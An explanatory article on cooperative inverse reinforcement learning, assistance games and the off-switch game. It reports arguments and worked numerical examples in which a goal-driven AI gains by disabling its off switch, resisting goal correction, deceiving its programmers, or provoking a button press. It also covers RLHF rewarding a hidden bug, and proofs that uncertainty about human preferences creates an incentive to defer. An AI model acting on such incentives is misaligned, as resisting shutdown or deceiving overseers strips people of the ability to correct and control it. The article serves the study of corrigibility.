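# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off switch: shutdown commands as evidence about human preferences

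## Why an AI might resist being switched off, and what CIRL proposes

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an AI system that works for a person without knowing exactly what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set it out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game between a human (H) and a robot (R), where "robot" stands for any AI system. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. Only the human knows them, so the robot has to infer them from what she does.

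Before CIRL, researchers had worried for some years that a capable machine with a fixed goal would have reason to keep people away from its off switch. Much of the interest in CIRL comes from its implication that a robot unsure of the wishes of the person it serves has its own reason to leave the switch alone. People usually have a reason for switching a machine off, so the robot can take the command as a sign that its plan was bad.

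### Why a fixed goal favours staying on

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing spoke of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote the remark in *The Off-Switch Game* and ask how hard this would be if the machine could influence whether it was switched off.

In the best-known argument that switching off an AI could be very hard, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claims that a chess-playing robot will resist attempts to turn it off unless its designers take special precautions. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so any action that leads to shutdown scores very badly by the robot's own measure of success (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The word "drive" in the 2008 paper's title means only a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

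A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose that a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, with utility 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and that there is a 10% chance that somebody presses the off switch on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9. Disabling it first has an expected utility of 1, or 0.95 if the detour lowers the utility by 0.05. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even though its utility function places no value on survival.

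Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the CIRL paper, used the same example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), where he described the machine's apparent wish to preserve itself as a logical consequence of having any purpose. Russell (2017) shortened this to "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" on a workshop slide.

Some critics objected that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs an instinct for self-preservation into it. The coffee example is a reply to this objection, but it depends on the robot maximising something, shutdown getting in the way of that, and the robot being able to find a way round the switch. A simple program does not meet these conditions. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Corrigibility* that making a weak agent stop at the press of a button is straightforward, and that the trouble starts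 only when an agent can consider disabling the code, blocking the button or talking its programmers out of pressing it.

The same reasoning applies to attempts to change the goal. Suppose the coffee robot discovers that its programmers meant it to fetch tea. A future spent fetching tea is a failure by its current goal, so the robot has a reason to prevent the correction. Knowing what the programmers intended does not remove that reason, because the robot is not designed to maximise what they intended.

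### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this worry into a design problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced their work that October, and they presented it at a workshop in January 2015. They call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they ask at least four things of it:

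- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The shutdown problem is a small, formal version of this. An agent acts, the programmers press a button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The task is to write a utility function under which the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and builds successor agents only if they obey the button too. In other respects, the agent should do the job its programmers gave it.

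Simply adding a reward for obeying the off switch can leave an agent with an incentive to prevent or provoke a press. Suppose its ordinary work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, the chance of a press is one half, and the reward for obeying is 4. The agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If deceiving the programmers reduces the value of its work by 1 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, the agent does better by deceiving them, because it then expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. If the programmers raise the reward to 20, honest work is worth 15 and deception only 10.1. But an action that reduces the value of the work by 1 and provokes the programmers into pressing nine times out of ten is then worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both failures, and they note that the second could lead an agent to do deliberate harm in order to get its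 button pressed. Setting the reward at exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example, an idea that leads to a technique called utility indifference. However, they reported no utility function that met all of their conditions.

They also considered, and largely dismissed, the idea behind CIRL, which is to build an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function and learns about it from people's reactions. Their counterexample is an agent instructed to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers expect to be able to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent does keep learning, but it investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain only about what meets the programmers' mistaken definition of its goal, so their protests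 cannot change the definition.

### Inferring what someone wants

In another version of the kitchen example, nobody has told the robot what to fetch, and it is uncertain whether its owner wants coffee or tea. The right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth 2. A rule that assigns such values to outcomes is called a reward function. Before breakfast, the robot gives coffee a probability of 0.6 and tea 0.4. These starting probabilities are its prior. Under this prior, fetching coffee has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, compared with 5.2 for tea.

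Then she takes down the teapot. Suppose that people who want tea do this on 80% of mornings and people who want coffee on 10%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives tea a new probability of

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84.

The revised probabilities are the posterior. On the posterior, tea is worth about 8.7 and coffee about 3.3, so the robot fetches tea.

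If the robot had been unable to observe anything before choosing, it would have fetched coffee, just as a robot with no uncertainty would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is why much of AI research could ignore uncertainty about the objective, because an agent that will never learn more about its reward may as well act on its average estimate. Uncertainty affects behaviour only when the agent may still receive evidence, and a person who can switch the robot off is a source of evidence.

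Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, which is a strong assumption to make about people. Even optimal behaviour usually fits many different reward functions.

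Inverse reinforcement learning has two further defects as a way to build a helpful robot. The first is that a robot that watches its owner's morning routine and adopts her reward function as its own will, as Hadfield-Menell joked in an interview with the podcast AXRP, wash its own face and try to drink the coffee. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise reward for her and use what it learns to do that better. The second, deeper defect is that the method treats the person as though nobody were watching, while someone who knows that a robot is learning from her may behave quite differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach, and that she would do better to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is. CIRL is called "cooperative" because it treats the human as a player with a reason to teach, rather than only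 as something to observe.

### Russell's three principles

Russell has put the same idea forward as a general programme for AI. In what he calls the standard model, people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He objects that outside the laboratory nobody can write the objective down completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will defend even a faulty objective against interference. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles instead, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

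1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is at first uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell intends the principles as guidance for the people who design AI systems, not as rules to write into the code. He defines both preferences and behaviour broadly. Preferences cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and behaviour includes any choice between options, so pressing an off switch counts as behaviour.

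Under the first principle, the robot values coffee only because somebody wants it, so the earlier calculation, in which a delivered cup was always worth 1, no longer applies. The second principle allows for the robot being wrong, and the third gives it a way to find out. In his 2016 Scientific American article, Russell concluded that such a robot benefits from being switched off, because it understands that the human will press the switch to stop it from acting against her values. Among the difficulties he listed is that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions do not always reflect what they value. If the human presses the switch by mistake and the robot treats this as a considered judgement, it will learn the wrong thing about her values.

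### From hidden goals to assistance games

The idea of a helper that must infer a person's goal is older than CIRL. Alan Fern and three co-authors presented a first version in 2007, and Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named the model a "hidden-goal MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical description of acting step by step in a changing world. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the full account. It describes an assistant that sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not her goal, which might be the dish she means to cook or the folder she wants to open. The researchers tested such assistants in two game-like environments and on a tool for finding folders on a computer, and in all three the assistants substantially reduced the user's effort. The research aimed to save people work and did not address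 shutdown.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" followed in 2016 and describes the hidden-goal model as a special case of CIRL. Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, behaving according to a fixed pattern that the assistant has to predict. In CIRL, the person also chooses her actions, and can choose them to inform the robot. "The Off-Switch Game", by the same four authors, appeared as a preprint later in 2016 and in conference proceedings in 2017. It reduces the interaction to one decision, in which the robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human's answer.

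The name "assistance game" came later, and its usage is not quite settled. Russell treats it as the new name for CIRL games, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also uses the two terms for one framework. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace assistance games back to both Fern's group and Hadfield-Menell's. Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the simplest base case of a wider class in the AXRP interview. The wider sense is more useful because it includes games in which the human and the robot see different parts of the world.

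Soares and colleagues started from an agent with its own goal and looked for an addition that would make it tolerate a shutdown button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead start from an agent whose goal is the human's good, and they add nothing about the button. They claim that uncertainty about the human's preferences is enough to give the agent a positive incentive to keep its off switch working, provided that the human is not too irrational in using it.

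## The CIRL game and the agents built to play it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define CIRL as a two-player Markov game, which means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and on what the players do in it. The game has these parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in. A state of the kitchen might record where the cups are and what is on the table.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
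- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players choose aᴴ and aᴿ.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. A reward parameter θ fixes what the human values, and it stays the same for the whole game.
- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward at each step, a single number that counts for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter. Both players know it, and it supplies the robot's prior.
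- γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its value.

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. At each step, the players observe the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward, which the robot doesn't see, and the state changes. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described the rewards as a part of the world that only the person observes. If the robot could see them, it could often work out θ from them.

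A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Both the human's and the robot's policies can use everything that has happened so far, but only the human's can use θ. The value of a pair of policies is the expected sum of discounted rewards, and the optimal pair has the highest value.

In the kitchen example, θ is either coffee or tea. Suppose it is tea. The human takes down the teapot, the robot revises its probabilities and fetches tea, and both players earn 10. With the teapot habits assumed earlier, the pair earns 8.88 on average, compared with 6.8 if the robot sees nothing before it chooses. In a CIRL game, however, the human chooses those habits. If she takes down the teapot whenever she wants tea and never when she wants coffee, the robot always fetches the right drink and the average rises to 10. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither needs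 a separate incentive.

The shared reward also explains why the robot does not start wanting coffee for itself. The human having a cup of coffee and the robot having one are different states, and only the first produces reward. The robot's objective stays fixed while its probabilities for θ change, so when it learns that she wants tea, it learns more about the goal it already has.

Economists study a similar relationship between an employer and an employee, which is difficult because the employee has desires of his own. A CIRL robot has no desires of its own, so it can go wrong only through ignorance of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume this rather than prove it, taking for granted that designers who knew the correct reward function could program it into the robot.

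### From two players to one

Finding the best pair of policies is easier in CIRL than it can be in other cooperative games where players see different things, because the only hidden information in CIRL is θ, and only one player knows it. In those other games, the time needed to compute a joint plan can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, partly because each player has to reason about everything the others might have seen.

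Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single agent, an imagined coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule covering every possible θ, such as "take down the teapot if you want tea, and otherwise wait". The coordinator then watches what the human does and revises its probabilities for θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state. Each state of the POMDP combines s and θ, so there are |S|·|Θ| states. A kitchen with 100 possible arrangements and two possible drinks has 200.

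The robot therefore needs to remember only its posterior over θ. In a POMDP, an agent can act optimally using its current probabilities for the hidden state, regardless of how it arrived at them. The robot can see s, so it needs probabilities only for θ. If the probability of tea is 0.84, it doesn't matter whether the evidence was a teapot this morning or a remark last week. The theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal pair of policies works this way.

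The coordinator is imaginary, though, so for the reduction to work, the players themselves must agree on a joint plan before the human learns θ, and then stick to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave the problem to later research. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) give an example of what can go wrong. A person presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. If the robot takes each button to mean the other color, and the person knows it, she will press the red button to get the blue object, and neither of them has a reason to change. People tend to settle on matching the colors, but the definition of the game does not favor that code over the reversed one.

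A human and an assistant who interact repeatedly can learn a code instead of agreeing on one beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* presents the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for such repeated interactions. It measures performance by "assistance regret", which is how far the pair's total reward falls short of what the best joint policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned.

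### Why teaching beats expert behaviour

The human gave up nothing to teach the robot in the teapot example, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give an example in which she has to sacrifice something. She makes office supplies once while the robot watches, and then the robot makes some on its own. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. She can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

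The robot gets no more evidence about θ after her turn, so its best choice is to act as if θ were equal to the mean of its posterior. If that mean is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot therefore makes 90 staples if m is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each if m is in between.

Suppose first that she behaves like an expert working alone and immediately makes whatever is worth most to her. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only at exactly 0.5, where all three choices tie. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5. The mean of θ is then 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples.

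Now suppose that she knows how the robot will respond. Her choice settles both turns:

- Two staples lead to 90 more, for a total of 92(1 − θ).
- Two paperclips lead to 90 more, for a total of 92θ.
- One of each leads to 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51.

Making one of each is best when θ lies between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554), because 51 then exceeds both of the other totals. At θ = 0.49, an expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot adds 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 0.02 less on her own turn, but the robot's output is worth 50, so the total rises from 46.92 to 51.

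The robot's responses remain correct once it knows she is choosing this way. If she makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and still makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it infers a mean of 0.5 for θ and still makes 50 of each. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that expert behaviour is not always the best response to a robot that expects an expert.

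The average benefit is small here because θ falls in the middle range only about 11% of the time. Over all values of θ, teaching raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.27. A robot that knew θ from the start would raise it only to about 69.28, so her single lesson makes up nearly all of the loss caused by the robot's ignorance. The robot cannot tell from an expert's two staples how weak her preference is, and it then acts on that preference by producing 45 times as much as she did.

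Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration in a larger simulation of a robot moving around a grid. The reward at each square depended on its distance from known points, 3 in one version and 10 in the other, and θ gave each point a weight between −1 and 1. For the first half of the time, the human steered and the robot watched. The robot then started again from a random square and steered itself. The simulated human gave either an expert demonstration or an instructive one. To produce the instructive one, an algorithm searched for a path that earned reward and also gave a representative picture of what θ favours.

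The comparison used 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. With both 3 and 10 points, the instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its imperfect estimate of θ, and two measures of the error in that estimate. In the illustrated example, the expert drove straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that square was. The instructive path also visited a second area of high reward.

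A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the human's behaviour to be, and an intermediate assumption worked best. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from watching, while one that assumes the human acts optimally cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that have the same best path.

Algorithms played the human throughout, so the experiment shows which demonstrations would help such a robot but does not test whether people would give them. The game also had no off switch. The players could only move or wait, and nobody supervised the robot in the second half.

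### Solving small games exactly

The coordinator method assumes a perfectly rational human. With a more realistic one, the players face a regress in which the robot has to estimate θ, the human has to estimate what the robot believes about θ, the robot has to estimate that estimate, and so on. Fisac and colleagues deal with this by borrowing a model of teaching from cognitive science. Their human is noisily rational, meaning she errs at random but less often when more is at stake. She judges each action by the reward it will bring the team, including through its effect on the robot's later help. The robot knows this is how she chooses and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ. Her choices and the robot's interpretation of them depend on each other, so the method works backwards from the last step of the game, looking for a point at which the two are consistent. Fisac and colleagues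 call her behaviour "pedagogic" and the robot's reading of it "pragmatic".

They tried this in a simulated kitchen. In one game, the human wants soup but the robot initially expects salad, and she waits instead of chopping spinach. A robot that treats her as an expert working alone does not infer from this that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so it helps make soup. In games with four recipes, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time when the human made occasional errors, compared with 46% under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With a perfectly rational human, the figures were 100% and 71%. With a very erratic one, they fell to 29% and 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

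Computing these solutions was still slow. The coordinator has to consider every possible rule for the human, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. With three possible actions and two recipes, there are 3² = 9 rules, but with ten recipes there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm that avoids listing them. Each plan for the robot specifies how it would respond to anything the human might do. Since the human knows θ, the algorithm can compute her best action for each θ and discard the rest. This reduces the number of options to search at each step from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|.

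The new method cut the computing time for a cooking game with three recipes and two ingredients from about 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. The new method also works when the human makes errors, as long as her probability of choosing each action depends on its value to her.

Malik and colleagues could then study how the players behave in harder games. In one solution, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would be wasteful if she were alone, but any ingredient might confuse the robot, and it can infer exactly what she wants from the pause. The pairs in these games always made the right dish, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time. A small pilot study suggested that real people also teach when they work with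 a robot, though Malik and colleagues call this evidence very preliminary.

The most recent method in this line needs just one round of reasoning about the other player. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) describes a block-building task that shows why this reasoning is needed. The task starts with two stacked blocks, and the human and then the robot each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

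Suppose that the human wants A but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2. If she puts her block at the side, a robot that takes her for an expert working alone reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its posterior for A is

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and completes that. Nothing she can do will get her shape A, and the same is true whenever the robot's prior for A is below 1/3.

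A pragmatic robot reasons one step further. A person who wanted B and knew how the simpler robot would interpret her would put her block on top to avoid any doubt, since doing so would not reduce her reward. The pragmatic robot therefore concludes that a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning yields an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signal and sending it does not reduce the reward. Computing the policies is then about as easy as planning with θ already known. The office-supplies game does not meet these conditions, because three actions cannot represent every value of θ and an honest signal may reduce the human's reward.

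They call the resulting robot "corrigible", but by that they mean that the human can steer it to any goal from any starting belief. The task has no off switch, so the robot never has to decide whether to let somebody stop it.

Critics also say that pragmatic robots depend too heavily on the assumption that the person is teaching. In the block task, suppose that people want A 20% of the time, as the robot's prior says, and that they do not teach. Those who want B then put their block at the side half the time. The simpler robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot takes every block at the side as a request for A, so it is right only 60% of the time. If people do teach, the pragmatic robot is always right and the simpler one is still right only 80% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome whether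 or not the assumption holds. That is true for someone who has learned how the robot interprets their actions, but it is little help to a new user who is just doing the task.

### AssistanceZero

All these games are tiny. Laidlaw and colleagues count fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies, whose players did tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. Even at that scale, neural networks trained by Woodward and colleagues developed ways to share information, seek it and answer questions, according to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024).

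Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that cannot see her plan tries to help. The plan, θ, specifies what belongs at each position in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to both players' reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

At this size, Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, instead of looking for a jointly optimal pair of policies. This requires no agreement beforehand, but it makes the assistant dependent on the quality of the model. They tried eight models, some built from recordings of five people playing 18 games. Models that only maximised reward built houses much faster than real people and predicted people's moves badly, and the assistants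 trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of the recorded players with planning.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, the assistant did not know the plan and placed mostly wrong blocks, so acting lowered its reward. They then tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but they warn that the result is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself. Their best PPO assistant built about 7% of the house.

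AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, separates working out the house plan from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network takes in the history of the game and produces a choice of action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the human's next move, and a probability for each type of block at each position. The block probabilities serve as the posterior. The algorithm uses them to search through possible continuations of the game, then trains the network on the results. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

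Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. The first learned to predict a human builder's next action without seeing the plan, and acted when it was confident. The second started from the first and learned to imitate an expert human assistant through supervised fine-tuning. The simulated human in this comparison was a more capable builder.

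| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also tested the assistants. After a practice round, each built the same house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

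Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When it had placed several blocks wrongly and the person broke one or two, it broke the rest itself. This is the closest behaviour in these experiments to treating a shutdown command as evidence, because the assistant takes a person's interference as a sign that its plan was wrong. But the players could only move, place blocks, break blocks or wait. The assistant had no off switch, and the study did not test whether it would let a person stop it.

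It is also unclear how far the theory describes the trained assistant's behavior. AssistanceZero performed just as well when it skipped the search and took its network's top-ranked action. In that mode, it does not use its explicit probabilities for θ to choose actions, so any uncertainty that guides it is implicit in the network. In an AXRP interview that predates AssistanceZero, Hadfield-Menell said that building current systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because the available methods could not track the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need. AssistanceZero handles far more goals than its predecessors, but all of those goals are houses to build in Minecraft.

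### Learning from human ratings

Developers commonly train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Like CIRL, RLHF infers preferences from human behaviour, but it rewards the assistant for predicted approval.

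Suppose a coding assistant can write a plain program that works or a neater one with a hidden bug. The plain program is worth 10 to the user and the neater one 2, but people who cannot see the bug rate the plain one 8 and the neater one 9. An assistant trained on these ratings will write the neater program. In an assistance game, the reward is what the program is really worth to the user, so the assistant should write the plain one. The ratings are only evidence about θ, and the assistant gains nothing by misleading the people who give them.

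During training, something has to supply the true reward. In Minecraft, the simulator has access to the plan. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest starting from a large set of written task descriptions. One language model would play a user with a given task, and another would judge from the description whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the reward could come from tests that the user does not see. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that the incentive to deceive would be weaker.

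They also have not shown that an assistance game produces a better assistant than RLHF. They left full RLHF out of the Minecraft comparison because people would have had to rate single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

In RLHF, learning about preferences also usually ends before the assistant starts work. The comparisons typically concern a single reply, so the assistant has little reason to ask a question whose answer would help it later. In some assistance games, the robot can keep learning while it acts. In the office-supplies game, however, the robot learns first and acts afterwards, and in the second phase it behaves exactly like a robot with a fixed reward function. It would learn nothing from a shutdown command in that phase, because it has stopped revising its probabilities for θ. A shutdown command can count as evidence only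 if the robot is still learning when the human gives it.

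## How a shutdown command becomes evidence

In the office-supplies game, the human acts before the robot starts work and can't change its plans afterwards. The off-switch game lets her respond just before the robot acts. The robot considers one action, the human replies once, and the game ends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this very small game as an abstract model, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, of many messier situations, including ones that involve deception or physical force.

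### The moves and the payoffs

Let U be what the action would be worth to the human, compared with the robot being off. U does the job of θ here: the human knows it, and the robot has only a prior. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act without asking, which gives the human U. Disabling the off switch falls under this heading, as does any other way of getting round her.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
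- It can defer, which means telling her what it proposes to do and waiting for her reply. If she allows the action, the robot carries it out and she gets U. If she presses the off switch, she gets 0.

As in any CIRL game, the human and the robot receive the same payoff. The payoff of 0 for switching the robot off is only a reference point. If switching it off halfway through a repair would flood the kitchen, the flood has a payoff of 0, and U for finishing the repair is high.

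In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether the human gets to use the switch. When Filan (2021) asked on AXRP why the human doesn't simply turn the robot off, Hadfield-Menell answered that the game is meant to measure a robot's incentive to bypass oversight, so the robot must have the option of bypassing it.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A press contributes nothing to the payoff, so the expected value of deferring is E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average under the robot's beliefs. Without consulting her, the robot can expect E[U] from acting or 0 from switching itself off, and it would choose the larger. The gain from deferring is the difference:

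Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Suppose a robot is considering rearranging the kitchen cupboards. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the human liking the new arrangement, which would be worth 10, and 0.3 to her hating it, which would be worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a robot that could not ask would rearrange the cupboards. If she allows the plan only when she will like the result, deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The gain from deferring, Δ, is therefore 7 − 1 = 6.

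### Theorem 1

A rational human allows an action exactly when it is worth at least zero to her, so π(U) is 1 when U ≥ 0 and 0 when U < 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot faces such a human, Δ is never negative, and that Δ is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good (U > 0) and some to its being bad (U < 0).

The proof compares deferring with each alternative in turn. Deferring and acting lead to different results only if the human presses the switch, which she does only when U is negative. Acting would then have produced U, while deferring produces 0. Deferring therefore beats acting by

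Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0],

which is the expected harm that her press prevents.

Deferring and switching off lead to different results only if she allows the action. Deferring then produces U, while switching off produces 0, so deferring is better by

Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0],

the expected benefit of the action when it is good.

Δ is the advantage of deferring over the better alternative, so it equals the smaller of these two quantities. Neither can be negative, which proves the first claim. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both are positive, which proves the second. For the cupboards, the prevented harm is 0.3 × 20 = 6 and the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so Δ is 6, as before.

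If the robot is certain that the action is good, a press would prevent no harm, so Δ is zero. The robot then has no reason to defer, but if the human is rational, it has no reason to disable the switch either. The theorem does not rule out other ways to make a machine accept shutdown. A large enough reward for being off would also work, with the side effects that Soares and colleagues described.

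### What the robot learns from a press

The theorem concerns the robot's choice before the human replies, and Bayes' rule gives the robot's beliefs after she does. The posterior probability of each value of U is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that she would press the switch at that value, which is 1 − π(U). For a rational human, this probability is 1 when U is negative and 0 otherwise. A press therefore rules out every value of U from zero upwards and leaves the relative probabilities of the negative values unchanged.

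After the human presses the off switch, the plan's expected value is negative, however promising it looked before. In the cupboard example, it falls from 1 to −20. Being off is worth 0, so if someone handed the decision back to the robot, it would switch itself off. Permission rules out the negative values and raises the expected value to 10, so the robot would go ahead, again agreeing with the human.

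A robot with a fixed goal could also learn from a press of the off switch that the human disliked its plan, but it would value the plan as highly as before. The robot in the off-switch game is trying to maximise the human's utility, so her dislike is direct evidence about how much the plan is worth.

### Russell's hotel

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the theorem with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) restates the example and calls the assistant Rob and the user Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so Rob books the room if it cannot ask her.

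If Rob proposes the booking instead, Alice approves it if its value is between 0 and 60. The chance of this is 60%, and the average value is then 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, so Δ is 8. If she refuses, Rob concludes that the value was between −40 and 0, with an average of −20, so he is better off without the booking.

Neth also gives a version in which Rob is more confident. The possible values now run from −10 to 90, so there is a 90% chance that Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5. Rob still does better by asking, but he gains much less from it than before.

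The gain shrinks faster than the chance that the hotel is bad. Both ranges are 100 wide, but the second extends only a quarter as far below zero, so a bad hotel is a quarter as likely and does a quarter as much harm on average. The gain therefore falls to a sixteenth, from 8 to 0.5. With a range from −1 to 99, it would fall to 0.005.

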